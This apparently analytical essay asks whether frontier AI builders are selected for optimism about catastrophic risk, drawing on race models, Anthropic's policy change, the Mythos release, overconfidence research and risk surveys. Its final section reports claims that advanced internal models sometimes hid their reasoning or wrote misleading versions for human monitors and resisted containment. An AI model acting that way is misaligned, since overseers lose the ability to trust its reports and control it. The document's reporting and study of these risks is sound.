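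Pessimists about the risk race almost as readily as optimists here. A developer who puts the risk at 20 percent races once the prize reaches 1.25, compared with 1.05 for one who puts it at 5 percent. A developer's belief that its system is safer than a rival's matters much more. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20, a developer who thinks its system is five percentage points safer expects to lose nothing by going first, even without a prize.

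This result assumes that if one developer waits, the other deploys with the same risk, so waiting can't prevent a catastrophe. If the other would wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for that possibility in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The paper bases that figure on expert surveys and counts permanent loss of control as well as extinction as a catastrophe. Median forecasts for extinction alone are often around 5 percent. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally capable states.

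| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 0.3, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two figures, each state prefers to pause if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise races. A state that is well ahead may pause while the other races to catch up.

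Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but a small change to their formulas can account for them. Suppose that C is 4 and the conditions are those in the first row. Two states that both put the risk from racing at 15 percent could agree to pause. If one of them instead puts it at 5 percent, it will race even if the other pauses, because at that risk it would pause only if C were above about 6.8. The more worried state then races too, so one optimist is enough to prevent the agreement.

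In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the common assumption that a state does best by racing whatever its rival does. They argue that racing adds several catastrophic risks, including an AI takeover and a preventive war, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser. They accept that racing may make sense against a rival who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible, partly because each state can influence what the other does. On this view, a race can result from too much pessimism about rivals as well as too much optimism about AI.

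Roussel and colleagues think an agreement is becoming more plausible, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But concern among experts and voters doesn't necessarily change what governments do. In February 2026, Anthropic found that American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

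That assessment accompanied a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Since 2023 the company had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The new version keeps the existing safeguards but turns many of the stricter ones planned for later models into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful companies would fall too far behind to do useful safety work. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

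Anthropic gave three further reasons: ambiguous evidence about risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company might be unable to achieve alone. One such safeguard is protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND calls "currently not possible".

Here a leading developer endorses the weak form of the argument's third premise, that a hasty company sets a speed that others match. However, this is a prediction. Anthropic writes that the situation "has not yet arisen", so no reckless rival had overtaken a company that paused. A company may also have weak protections because it cares less about the public, not because it thinks the risk is low. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in dropping the promise, and it cited "heightened competition" in a statement that Firstpost reported. According to Semafor,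 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both of which resemble conditions in the race models. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are as good. A single close competitor with weak safeguards therefore frees Anthropic from both commitments, though it could still choose to wait.

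The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund point out that it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones. They already thought a pause was unlikely. They also explain how the promise could distort the company's judgement. Admitting that a model had reached a dangerous threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, so a rule meant to restrain optimists gave the company a reason to judge its models optimistically.

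Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably because it requires regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic has broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment if Anthropic can't. Companies across the industry could then become less cautious without becoming more optimistic about AI.

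### The release of Claude Mythos

Six weeks after dropping the promise, Anthropic still held back a model, Mythos Preview. The danger this time was a wave of cyberattacks rather than a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. On 7 April Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could first look for flaws in their own products (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks*, 2026). *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card, its account of a model's abilities and risks, without putting the model on sale.

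OpenAI followed on 14 April with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model adapted for defensive security work, which Willison (2026) took to be its answer to Mythos. SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) reported that OpenAI was opening its security programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. On 23 April, only 16 days after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 more widely (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported in May that tests suggested GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws.

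By June OpenAI was slightly ahead on at least one measure. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on a test of reproducing known security flaws, against 83.8 percent for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. According to the personal website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to a different model.

Anthropic could restrict its own model, but it could not keep the capability scarce for long. That supports the third premise, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was more optimistic. Developing a model like GPT-5.5 takes months, so OpenAI almost certainly didn't begin it in response to Mythos. OpenAI also showed some restraint. It had started its programme for vetting security researchers in February, before Mythos, and it offered the version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails only to vetted defenders. It may have released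 the ordinary version widely because it thought the danger was smaller, because it trusted its guardrails or because it wanted the customers.

The restriction still did some good if software makers used the extra days to fix flaws. Anthropic said it aimed to give them that time.

The American government applied the export controls to Anthropic, but OpenAI met little political resistance when it released a model that scored slightly higher. Capability alone therefore doesn't explain the government's response. Axios found no clear explanation, though it mentioned reports of personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration. An outside authority can evidently override a developer's judgement, but it won't necessarily act on a better estimate of the danger.

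### Whether money sets the pace instead

Perhaps developers go as fast as their chips, staff and funding allow, and their beliefs about risk make little difference. Anthropic was the first to reach Mythos's level of hacking ability, although it was worried enough about the danger to hold the model back. The heads of three rival companies also backed Amodei's call for slower progress. Someone who fears losing to a rival has a reason to want everyone to slow down, but someone who builds quickly only because they think AI is safe has little reason to want that. However, the three heads give up very little by voicing support.

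Beliefs and money can both matter because they affect different decisions. Money largely determines which companies can build a dangerous model and when, while beliefs can affect how long they test it and whom they let use it. If the best-funded developer were a year ahead, its own caution would largely determine the release date. But in the spring of 2026, OpenAI was only weeks behind Anthropic in hacking ability. In the pace example, a difference of about an eighth between two labs' risk estimates can change a release date by 16 days. When the leaders are only weeks apart, even slight optimism can therefore determine who releases first.

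Funding also depends partly on beliefs, since people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build are unlikely to seek investment for it. Two companies might therefore behave alike because competition forces them to, or because the people who would have behaved differently never started a company.

Anthropic kept Mythos, a valuable model, off the market after alarming test results. This is some evidence that money alone does not set the pace, though the restriction may also have been good publicity. A better test would compare how long different companies wait between finishing a model and releasing it. If leaders with lower risk estimates consistently wait less, even when their companies have similar funding and similarly capable models, their beliefs are probably affecting the pace. Replacing the most optimistic leader would change little if the wait depends mainly on how close the nearest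 competitor is.

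## Overconfidence and excess entry in other industries

Ordinary business is an easier place than AI to study whether optimists are more likely to build, because millions of people have started companies and researchers have asked some of them what they expected. *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) quotes official American figures showing that only a third of new businesses survive for ten years. Economists call it excess entry when more firms join a market than can succeed in it. One explanation is that founders overestimate their chances.

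### What new owners expect

In 1985, Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners, mostly by starting or buying a firm (*Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, 1988). They asked each owner for the odds of their own business succeeding, and then for the odds of "any business like yours" succeeding.

| Odds of success | Own business | Any similar business |
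|---|---|---|
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |
| Average answer | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |

Only 5 percent of owners thought their chances were worse than those of similar businesses, and 68 percent thought they were better. Earlier research had found that owners with more education, experience and money had better prospects, but these owners were hardly more optimistic than the rest. Together, these advantages explained about 1 percent of the variation in owners' estimates.

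It is hard to say how far off the owners were, partly because Cooper and colleagues let each owner decide what success meant. Earlier studies had found that between 50 and 71 percent of businesses closed or changed hands within five years, but an owner who sells or retires hasn't necessarily failed. *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, by Hogarth and Karelaia, cites later research by Headd, who found that about half of firms closed within four years and that owners considered about two thirds of those closures unsuccessful. That implies a failure rate of about one in three, so the owners' average estimate of 81 percent still looks somewhat too high.

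The survey can't show that optimism led these people into business, because they answered it after they had started, typically a year in. Cooper and colleagues suspect that people exaggerate the merits of an option once they have chosen it, as racetrack gamblers do after placing a bet.

### Camerer and Lovallo's entry game

In 1999 Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo published an experiment that measured confidence by what people did with money. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019), which reports a later replication, describes the design. In each round, every member of a group of 12 to 16 people had $10 and decided whether to enter a market, without seeing what the others chose. Everyone knew whether the market had room for two, four, six or eight firms. The top-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, with more for higher ranks, and the other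 entrants lost their $10.

The ranking was random in 12 rounds, and in another 12 it depended on skill at puzzles or a quiz about sport and current events. Participants took the test and learned their ranks only after making all their decisions, so they had to guess how good they were. Four of the eight groups answered an ordinary invitation. The other four learned from their invitation that their earnings would depend on skill, which presumably attracted people who thought they were good at quizzes.

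If at least as many people enter as the market has room for, the entrants' combined profit is

$50 − $10 × (entrants − capacity)

The combined profit falls to zero when there are five entrants too many. Up to about that point, entering is a fair bet for someone who knows nothing about their rank and doesn't mind risk. The table shows the average combined profit in the original experiment and in Danková and Servátka's two repeats, one in New Zealand dollars and the other with a prize of 500 Czech crowns.

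| Experiment | Random ranking | Ranking by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Original, all groups | $16.87 | −$1.56 |
| Original, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 |
| Original, invitation mentioned skill | $13.96 | −$13.13 |
| New Zealand, all groups | $29.27 | $26.15 |
| New Zealand, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 |
| New Zealand, invitation mentioned skill | $33.33 | $28.54 |
| Czech Republic, all groups | 235 crowns | 207 crowns |
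| Czech Republic, ordinary invitation | 260 crowns | 210 crowns |
| Czech Republic, invitation mentioned skill | 210 crowns | 204 crowns |

In the original experiment, when payoffs depended on skill instead of luck, roughly one more person entered per round among those who got the ordinary invitation, and nearly three more among those who knew that skill would matter. Only the second group lost money on average. Most participants forecast the number of entrants accurately. They expected the average entrant to do badly but thought they would do better themselves. People who had volunteered because they were good at quizzes failed to consider that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason, which Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

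That is close to the fourth premise of the argument about AI, that builders don't allow for the selection that made them builders. However, the result has not replicated well. Six of the original eight groups were all male, so Danková and Servátka recruited equal numbers of men and women, 118 people in New Zealand and 112 in the Czech Republic. The Czech groups did sums instead of a quiz, because men and women tend to do equally well at them. In both countries profits were lower when skill decided the ranking, but only by about 6 percent of the prize money, compared with 37 percent in the original. Chance could explain differences that small. Mentioning skill in the invitation did not significantly widen the difference in profits either.

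The presence of women probably isn't the whole reason. In New Zealand, men entered 48 percent of the time when the invitation had mentioned skill and 45 percent when it hadn't, a difference that could also be due to chance. If the original result were generally true of men, these men should have shown it. Women entered less often when the invitation had mentioned skill, 27 percent of the time instead of 43, which was reasonable because they scored lower on the sports quiz than the men in those groups.

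Even where people do enter more contests of skill, they may not be overconfident. *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry* reports an experiment in which people preferred uncertain odds to known ones when the outcome depended on their own skill. This preference raised entry regardless of how confident they were.

### Easy markets and hard ones

Overestimation is rating your performance too high in absolute terms, as when a runner expects to finish a marathon in four hours and takes five. Overplacement is rating yourself too high relative to others, as when a runner expects to beat most of the field and finishes near the back. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy show that people tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks but wrongly believe that others did better. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their performance but wrongly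 believe that they did better than others.

In *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry*, Cain, Moore and Haran (2013) gave 160 people two ten-question quizzes, one easy and one hard, and found both errors.

| Average | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 7.3 | 1.9 |
| Estimate of own score | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| Estimate of others' scores | 5.9 | 4.6 |

People who are unsure of a score guess towards the middle. They know less about other people's scores than about their own, so even without vanity, their guesses about others are even closer to the middle.

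The participants could then take a small gamble or compete for a prize on either quiz, where a higher rank among the entrants gave a better chance of winning. Sixty-four percent chose the easy quiz and 21 percent chose the hard one. Of the 103 people who chose the easy quiz, 81 would have had higher expected winnings on the hard one. Switching which quiz had the $90 prize and which had the $45 prize made little difference. Having people estimate their rivals' scores before choosing didn't help either. In an earlier round of the study, participants had correctly expected the easy contest to be more crowded, and most chose it anyway.

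Real industries show a similar pattern. Cain and colleagues asked 277 people at an American university how well they understood what it takes to run a successful business in various industries, and compared the answers with the rate of new firms in 118 of those industries. Industries that people thought they understood had higher rates of entry, even after allowing for obstacles such as regulation and startup costs. For every 10,000 existing firms, 446 new restaurants and bars opened each year, but only 113 banks and similar institutions. However, people may think an industry is easy because they see many others entering it.

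Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007), in *What Competition?*, studied founders, professionals who had considered founding a firm but decided not to, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups focused mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to their competitors. This leads to too much entry when a business looks easy, but it can also lead to too little. *Overconfidence*, a chapter on behavioural economics, notes that too few people entered when the industry in the experiment appeared difficult.

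Frontier AI is one of the hardest businesses, so these results predict that it will attract a small number of entrants who think they are unusually good, perhaps correctly, rather than a large number of overconfident founders. On Cain and colleagues' hard quiz, the 33 people who chose to compete were right in thinking they had scored slightly above average. But they thought they had answered 5.3 questions correctly, when the true figure was 2.3, and they overestimated their scores by more than the people who stayed out did.

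### Failures without overconfidence

Hogarth and Karelaia doubt that high failure rates are evidence of overconfidence. They simulate populations of 100 potential entrepreneurs, each with a true skill and an imperfect estimate of it. The correlation between the two is 0.5 in the main comparison. A business succeeds if its founder's skill is above a threshold, and people enter if their estimate is high enough to expect a profit. Hogarth and Karelaia repeat the simulation 50,000 times for each set of assumptions and count the failures.

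The table shows the share of entrants that fail in each of three markets. People in the underconfident population underestimate their skill by an average of 0.9 standard deviations, and people in the overconfident population overestimate it by the same amount.

| People skilled enough to succeed | Underconfident | Unbiased | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 15.3% | 23.5% | 28.8% |
| 31% | 20.2% | 34.9% | 50.1% |
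| 16% | 22.4% | 37.6% | 55.1% |

Even when people badly underrate themselves on average, between 15 and 22 percent of entrants fail. A few people still overestimate their skill by enough to enter, while capable people who underestimate theirs stay out and so are never counted among the failures. The same selection causes the winner's curse among unbiased bidders.

In the toughest market, only 1.4 percent of the unbiased population enters, and these entrants overrate their skill by an average of 1.3 standard deviations. A researcher who surveyed only them would conclude that entrepreneurs are overconfident, although the population they came from has no bias. Cooper and colleagues' survey has the same weakness, because it left out everyone who had considered starting a business and decided against it.

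Hogarth and Karelaia raise a similar objection to Camerer and Lovallo's experiment. When the ranking depends on skill rather than chance, people who think they are good have a reason to expect a high rank, so a higher rate of entry could be rational. This could explain the extra entry, but not why the groups who knew that skill would matter lost money. People who allow correctly for their own uncertainty, as the unbiased entrants do in Hogarth and Karelaia's model, should at least break even on average. The losses are therefore the best evidence of overconfidence in the original experiment, but Danková and Servátka didn't reproduce them.

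The model also suggests improving people's judgement of their own skill, which would reduce failures and let more capable people enter. Reducing everyone's confidence also prevents some failures, but it keeps more capable people out. If the correlation between estimated and true skill rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the toughest market, the failure rate falls from 37.5 percent to 8 percent and the number of entrants rises almost fivefold. Hogarth and Karelaia therefore reject the common view, which Armstrong shares, that society gains from entrepreneurs' overconfidence. Applied to AI, their result favours better ways of measuring risk over general appeals to developers to be humble.

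### Earnings, prizes and investors

Founders' earnings are another way to check their beliefs. Laferrière and colleagues cite Hamilton's finding that most people who become self-employed can expect lower and less predictable earnings than they would have as employees. They may be too optimistic, which would be a belief gap, or they may like being their own boss enough to accept lower pay, which would be a value gap. A taste for risk seems a less likely reason. Hogarth and Karelaia report that most studies find entrepreneurs no fonder of risk than other people, although these studies mostly leave out entrepreneurs who failed.

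Comparisons between countries fit the optimism explanation better. Koellinger, Minniti and Schade found that countries where entrepreneurs are more confident have more new businesses, and that these are less likely to survive. But Hogarth and Karelaia point out that the researchers measured confidence, not whether it was excessive. Wu and Knott's research on American banking suggests that founders judge the demand for their product reasonably well but overestimate their ability to manage the business.

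The way rewards are divided can also attract too many entrants, even when no one is overconfident about their skill. Laferrière and colleagues put 154 students into groups of 14. In each round, a student could take a safe 45 units or enter a market. In one version, all entrants shared the market's earnings equally, and in the other, one entrant picked at random took everything. For a given number of entrants, the average payoff was the same in both versions. If everyone maximised their average earnings, between 3 and 3.8 students would enter, but 4.4 entered when they shared the earnings and 6.1 when the winner took all. With six entrants, the average payoff is about 33 units, well below the safe 45.

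Laferrière and colleagues conclude that people give too much weight to small chances of a large prize. This could draw founders and investors into frontier AI if they expect one or two companies to take most of the profits. But the same tendency might also lead them to give too much weight to a small chance of catastrophe, if they count that loss at all.

Founders also need money, so investors help select them. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a study by Zacharakis and Shepherd in which 96 percent of 51 venture capitalists in Silicon Valley overestimated their ability to predict which new companies would succeed. In another study, by Khan, investors valued the desire for success most in a founder, and ventures whose founders had more of it tended to do worse. If AI investors choose the same way, a confident founder will find it easier to raise money than an equally able founder who has doubts.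 However, these studies are old and small, and a founder who is confident about making money may not be confident about safety.

### Business failure and harm to others

All these studies measure people's beliefs about their own success, whereas the argument about AI concerns beliefs about harm to everyone. The business evidence therefore mostly supports the claim that builders are optimistic about capabilities, and only indirectly supports the claim that they are optimistic about catastrophic risk.

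Founders of ordinary companies also bear most of the loss when they are wrong. About half of the owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey had put in at least $20,000 of their own money, and the typical owner worked 60 hours a week or more. They were still very optimistic, but bankruptcy eventually removes owners who are badly wrong about their prospects. An AI developer that underestimates the risk of a catastrophe can stay profitable until one happens, and may do better than its rivals because it spends less on safety.

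Overestimation and overplacement also matter differently in AI development than in other industries. Success in most markets depends on relative performance. A restaurant, for example, needs to be better than the others nearby. But whether an AI system escapes control depends on how good its safeguards are in absolute terms. The most careful developer could know that it was the most careful and still fall far short of what was needed, much like the people who rightly thought they were above average on the hard quiz but got fewer than half as many answers right as they believed.

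However, the quizzes can't show that AI developers make this mistake. People overestimated their scores on the hard quiz because the true scores were low and their guesses tended towards the middle. Optimists and pessimists disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. The same tendency will lead developers to overestimate their progress if the task is very hard and underestimate it if the task is fairly easy.

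Doctors, judges and fund managers are a closer comparison to AI developers than shopkeepers are, because their mistakes mainly hurt other people. Danková and Servátka cite evidence of overconfidence in doctors' diagnoses, and *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025), a paper on competitions for a prize, lists studies that found it in judges and fund managers. So overconfidence isn't limited to people who risk their own money, though none of this shows that doctors or judges got their jobs by being overconfident.

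The space shuttle is a closer parallel still, because it involved estimates of a rare disaster. After Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the official inquiry. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Two of the shuttle's 135 flights ended in disaster, so the engineers were far closer. The managers decided when to launch, and the astronauts bore the risk. But nobody recorded what the managers had believed before they were promoted, so we can't tell whether NASA picked optimists for the job or the job made them optimistic.

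## What AI builders believe about catastrophic risk

Several leaders of AI companies have given estimates of catastrophic risk that most people would find alarming. If they followed the pattern at NASA, where managers thought a shuttle disaster about a thousand times less likely than some of their engineers did, they would call the danger negligible. Their estimates count against the simplest version of the selection argument, in which people build AI because they believe it is safe.

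### What the companies' leaders have said

The table gives public statements by senior people at five companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Amodei's from an interview. Legg's and Altman's appear in the essay accompanying *If Anyone Builds It*, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the figures for Musk and Yann LeCun.

| Who | Estimate | Harm it covers |
|---|---|---|
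| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | 10 to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, through AI itself or through people and states |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI, by 2025 | 10 to 30% | "Doom", which the list does not define for each person |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind, 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2015 | No figure, but "probably the greatest threat" | The end of humanity |
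| Yann LeCun, then at Meta, by 2025 | Under 0.01% | "Doom", as for Musk |

Amodei's estimate combines the danger from AI itself with the danger from people, organisations and states, so his estimate for loss of control alone must be lower. His estimate for extinction must be lower too, since a civilisation can suffer a catastrophe without everyone dying. Second-hand lists also give different figures for the same person. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, published a month later, puts him at 50 percent.

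In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who considers predictions of imminent extinction irresponsible, finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive developers signed the statement (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026).

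It is harder to know whether the leaders act on these beliefs. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The essay accompanying *If Anyone Builds It* offers nearly the opposite guess, that some leaders repeat the arguments for extinction without feeling that it could really happen. It adds that in 2015 such talk could attract funding and make a founder sound visionary. Coxon had heard some of the private conversations, but had also just resigned in protest. The risk estimates that leaders give in public are too low if Coxon is right, while the essay's guess would mean that the beliefs guiding their decisions are more optimistic than their words.

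### Why someone who expects disaster might build

The same essay compares Amodei's figure with the standards of bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over 50 years. A 10 percent risk is 10,000 times that limit. If building AI were the only source of that risk, a developer who accepted it would have to believe that a catastrophe would be at most nine times as bad as success would be good. At a 25 percent risk, the maximum falls to three times.

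Some people in the industry may have values like that. Musk said in June 2025 that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it weren't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. A higher estimate of the risk might not change such a person's decision. The essay also describes an argument in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. The selection of optimists doesn't explain these differences in values.

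A developer with ordinary values could also build AI despite thinking that catastrophe is fairly likely. Suppose a founder believes that other companies will build AI anyway, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, and that founding a more careful company could reduce that chance to 18 percent. Founding the company looks right to them however bad the catastrophe would be. Selection might then favour people who are optimistic about their own effect on the risk, even if they think the overall risk is high.

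*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) shows how competition can keep companies developing AI even when they worry about catastrophe. In the main version of its model, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if it reduces the hazard by 33 times as much as would be needed to justify the same delay under a rule binding every lab. When the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the multiple is 6.9. Builders' high stated estimates of the risk are therefore compatible with a fast race, which is poor evidence that they think the risk is low.

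### Researchers, forecasters and the public

Whether the leaders count as optimists depends on what other people believe. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questions researchers who have published in the top AI conferences and journals. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts ran these surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 2,778 researchers took part, and 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

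Those researchers estimated the overall chance that AI causes a disaster. AI Impacts also asked them to estimate the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed humans at every task. Even then, only 38 percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, though other wordings of the question raised that share to as much as 51 percent (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

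| Group | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Catastrophe if development goes at full speed | 75% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Extinction or severe disempowerment if development is unimpeded | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |

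The 75 percent figure assumes a reckless pace, so it should be higher than an estimate that allows for caution, regulation or delay. Forecasters also disagree widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where specialists debated people with strong forecasting records, the middle 90 percent of non-zero estimates for human extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

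The Harvard audience's median answer was about ten times higher than that of the AI Impacts survey, from which the organisers adapted their question, even though the audience answered before hearing the speakers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress among the likely reasons, but people who attend an event on human extinction are plainly not typical. Self-selection could also bias, to a lesser degree, any survey that researchers are free to ignore.

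The public sounds more worried than most AI researchers. In October 2025, 53 percent of 1,770 American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk in September 2026. These answers are hard to turn into probabilities, because "somewhat likely" might mean 20 percent to one person and 70 percent to another.

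Questions about speed are easier to interpret. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". Most want AI slowed rather than stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Researchers may be moving the same way. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

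None of these surveys gives a separate risk estimate for staff at frontier companies. AI Impacts selects people by where they publish, so its sample can include academics, staff at ordinary technology firms and frontier developers. The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) come closest to a direct comparison. Everyone interviewed at a frontier company took seriously the idea that AI could automate AI research, and reported regular discussions of it at work. Academics said the people around them were sceptical after decades of unfulfilled promises about AI. This is a difference in optimism about what AI will be able to do, and the interviews don't show which group thinks powerful AI would be safer.

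Staff have also signed public statements. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that there was "a real risk" of capabilities outrunning people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the American government to support tools for slowing development across the industry. Signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The statement shows that some employees, including senior ones, are worried, but not how common that worry is, because employees who disagreed didn't sign. The same selection problem affects the figures of 10 percent or more that individual safety researchers have given, such as the one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

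### Optimistic compared with whom?

Amodei and Musk are more pessimistic than the typical AI researcher. The low end of each man's range is twice the researchers' median, though the estimates don't cover identical harms. The selection argument can still hold, because a person's overall estimate combines two beliefs that affect it in opposite ways.

Comparing people's overall estimates of catastrophic risk can hide selection for optimism about safety, because those estimates also depend on how likely people think superintelligence is. Suppose an academic thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence, and a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if someone does. The academic's overall estimate is 8 percent. A founder who is 90 percent sure that someone will build it, but sees only a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if they do, has an overall estimate of 13.5 percent.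 The founder's overall estimate is higher, even though the founder is far more optimistic about safety.

The second premise still holds if builders are more optimistic than other people who expect equally powerful AI. However, the answers to AI Impacts' conditional question cast some doubt even on this. When asked to imagine AI better than humans at everything, most researchers still gave less than a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Amodei's range also covers lesser catastrophes, so he could agree with them about extinction, but nothing suggests that he is much more optimistic.

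Builders look optimistic beside people who work on AI risk, but the comparison is partly circular, since many of those people chose the subject because their estimates were high. A fairer test would match people by background. Paul Christiano is one possible match for Amodei. They wrote an influential AI safety paper together in 2016 (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), and Christiano helped invent a training technique that made ChatGPT possible. Published lists give his estimate as 46 or 50 percent, about twice the top of Amodei's range. The pair fits the argument well, since only Amodei founded a frontier company, but it is one pair, picked after the fact, and the two men may have been estimating the risk of different harms.

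LeCun fits the simple version of the selection argument, but Meta did not lead the industry while he was there. Meta's case, like Mistral's, suggests that having the lowest estimate of catastrophic risk doesn't put a company in the lead.

### Who decides inside a company

The thousands of people who work at frontier AI companies disagree about the risk, though the unilateralist's curse treats each developer as one agent with one estimate. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced models sometimes hid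 their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for human monitors. Some insiders thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replied it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

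Worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented ones, so two dozen sources can't show what share of staff agree with them. Most of the doubts were also about release, which is a narrower question than whether AI will end civilisation. But the report is good evidence that a company can present one position in public while its staff have serious, informed disagreements.

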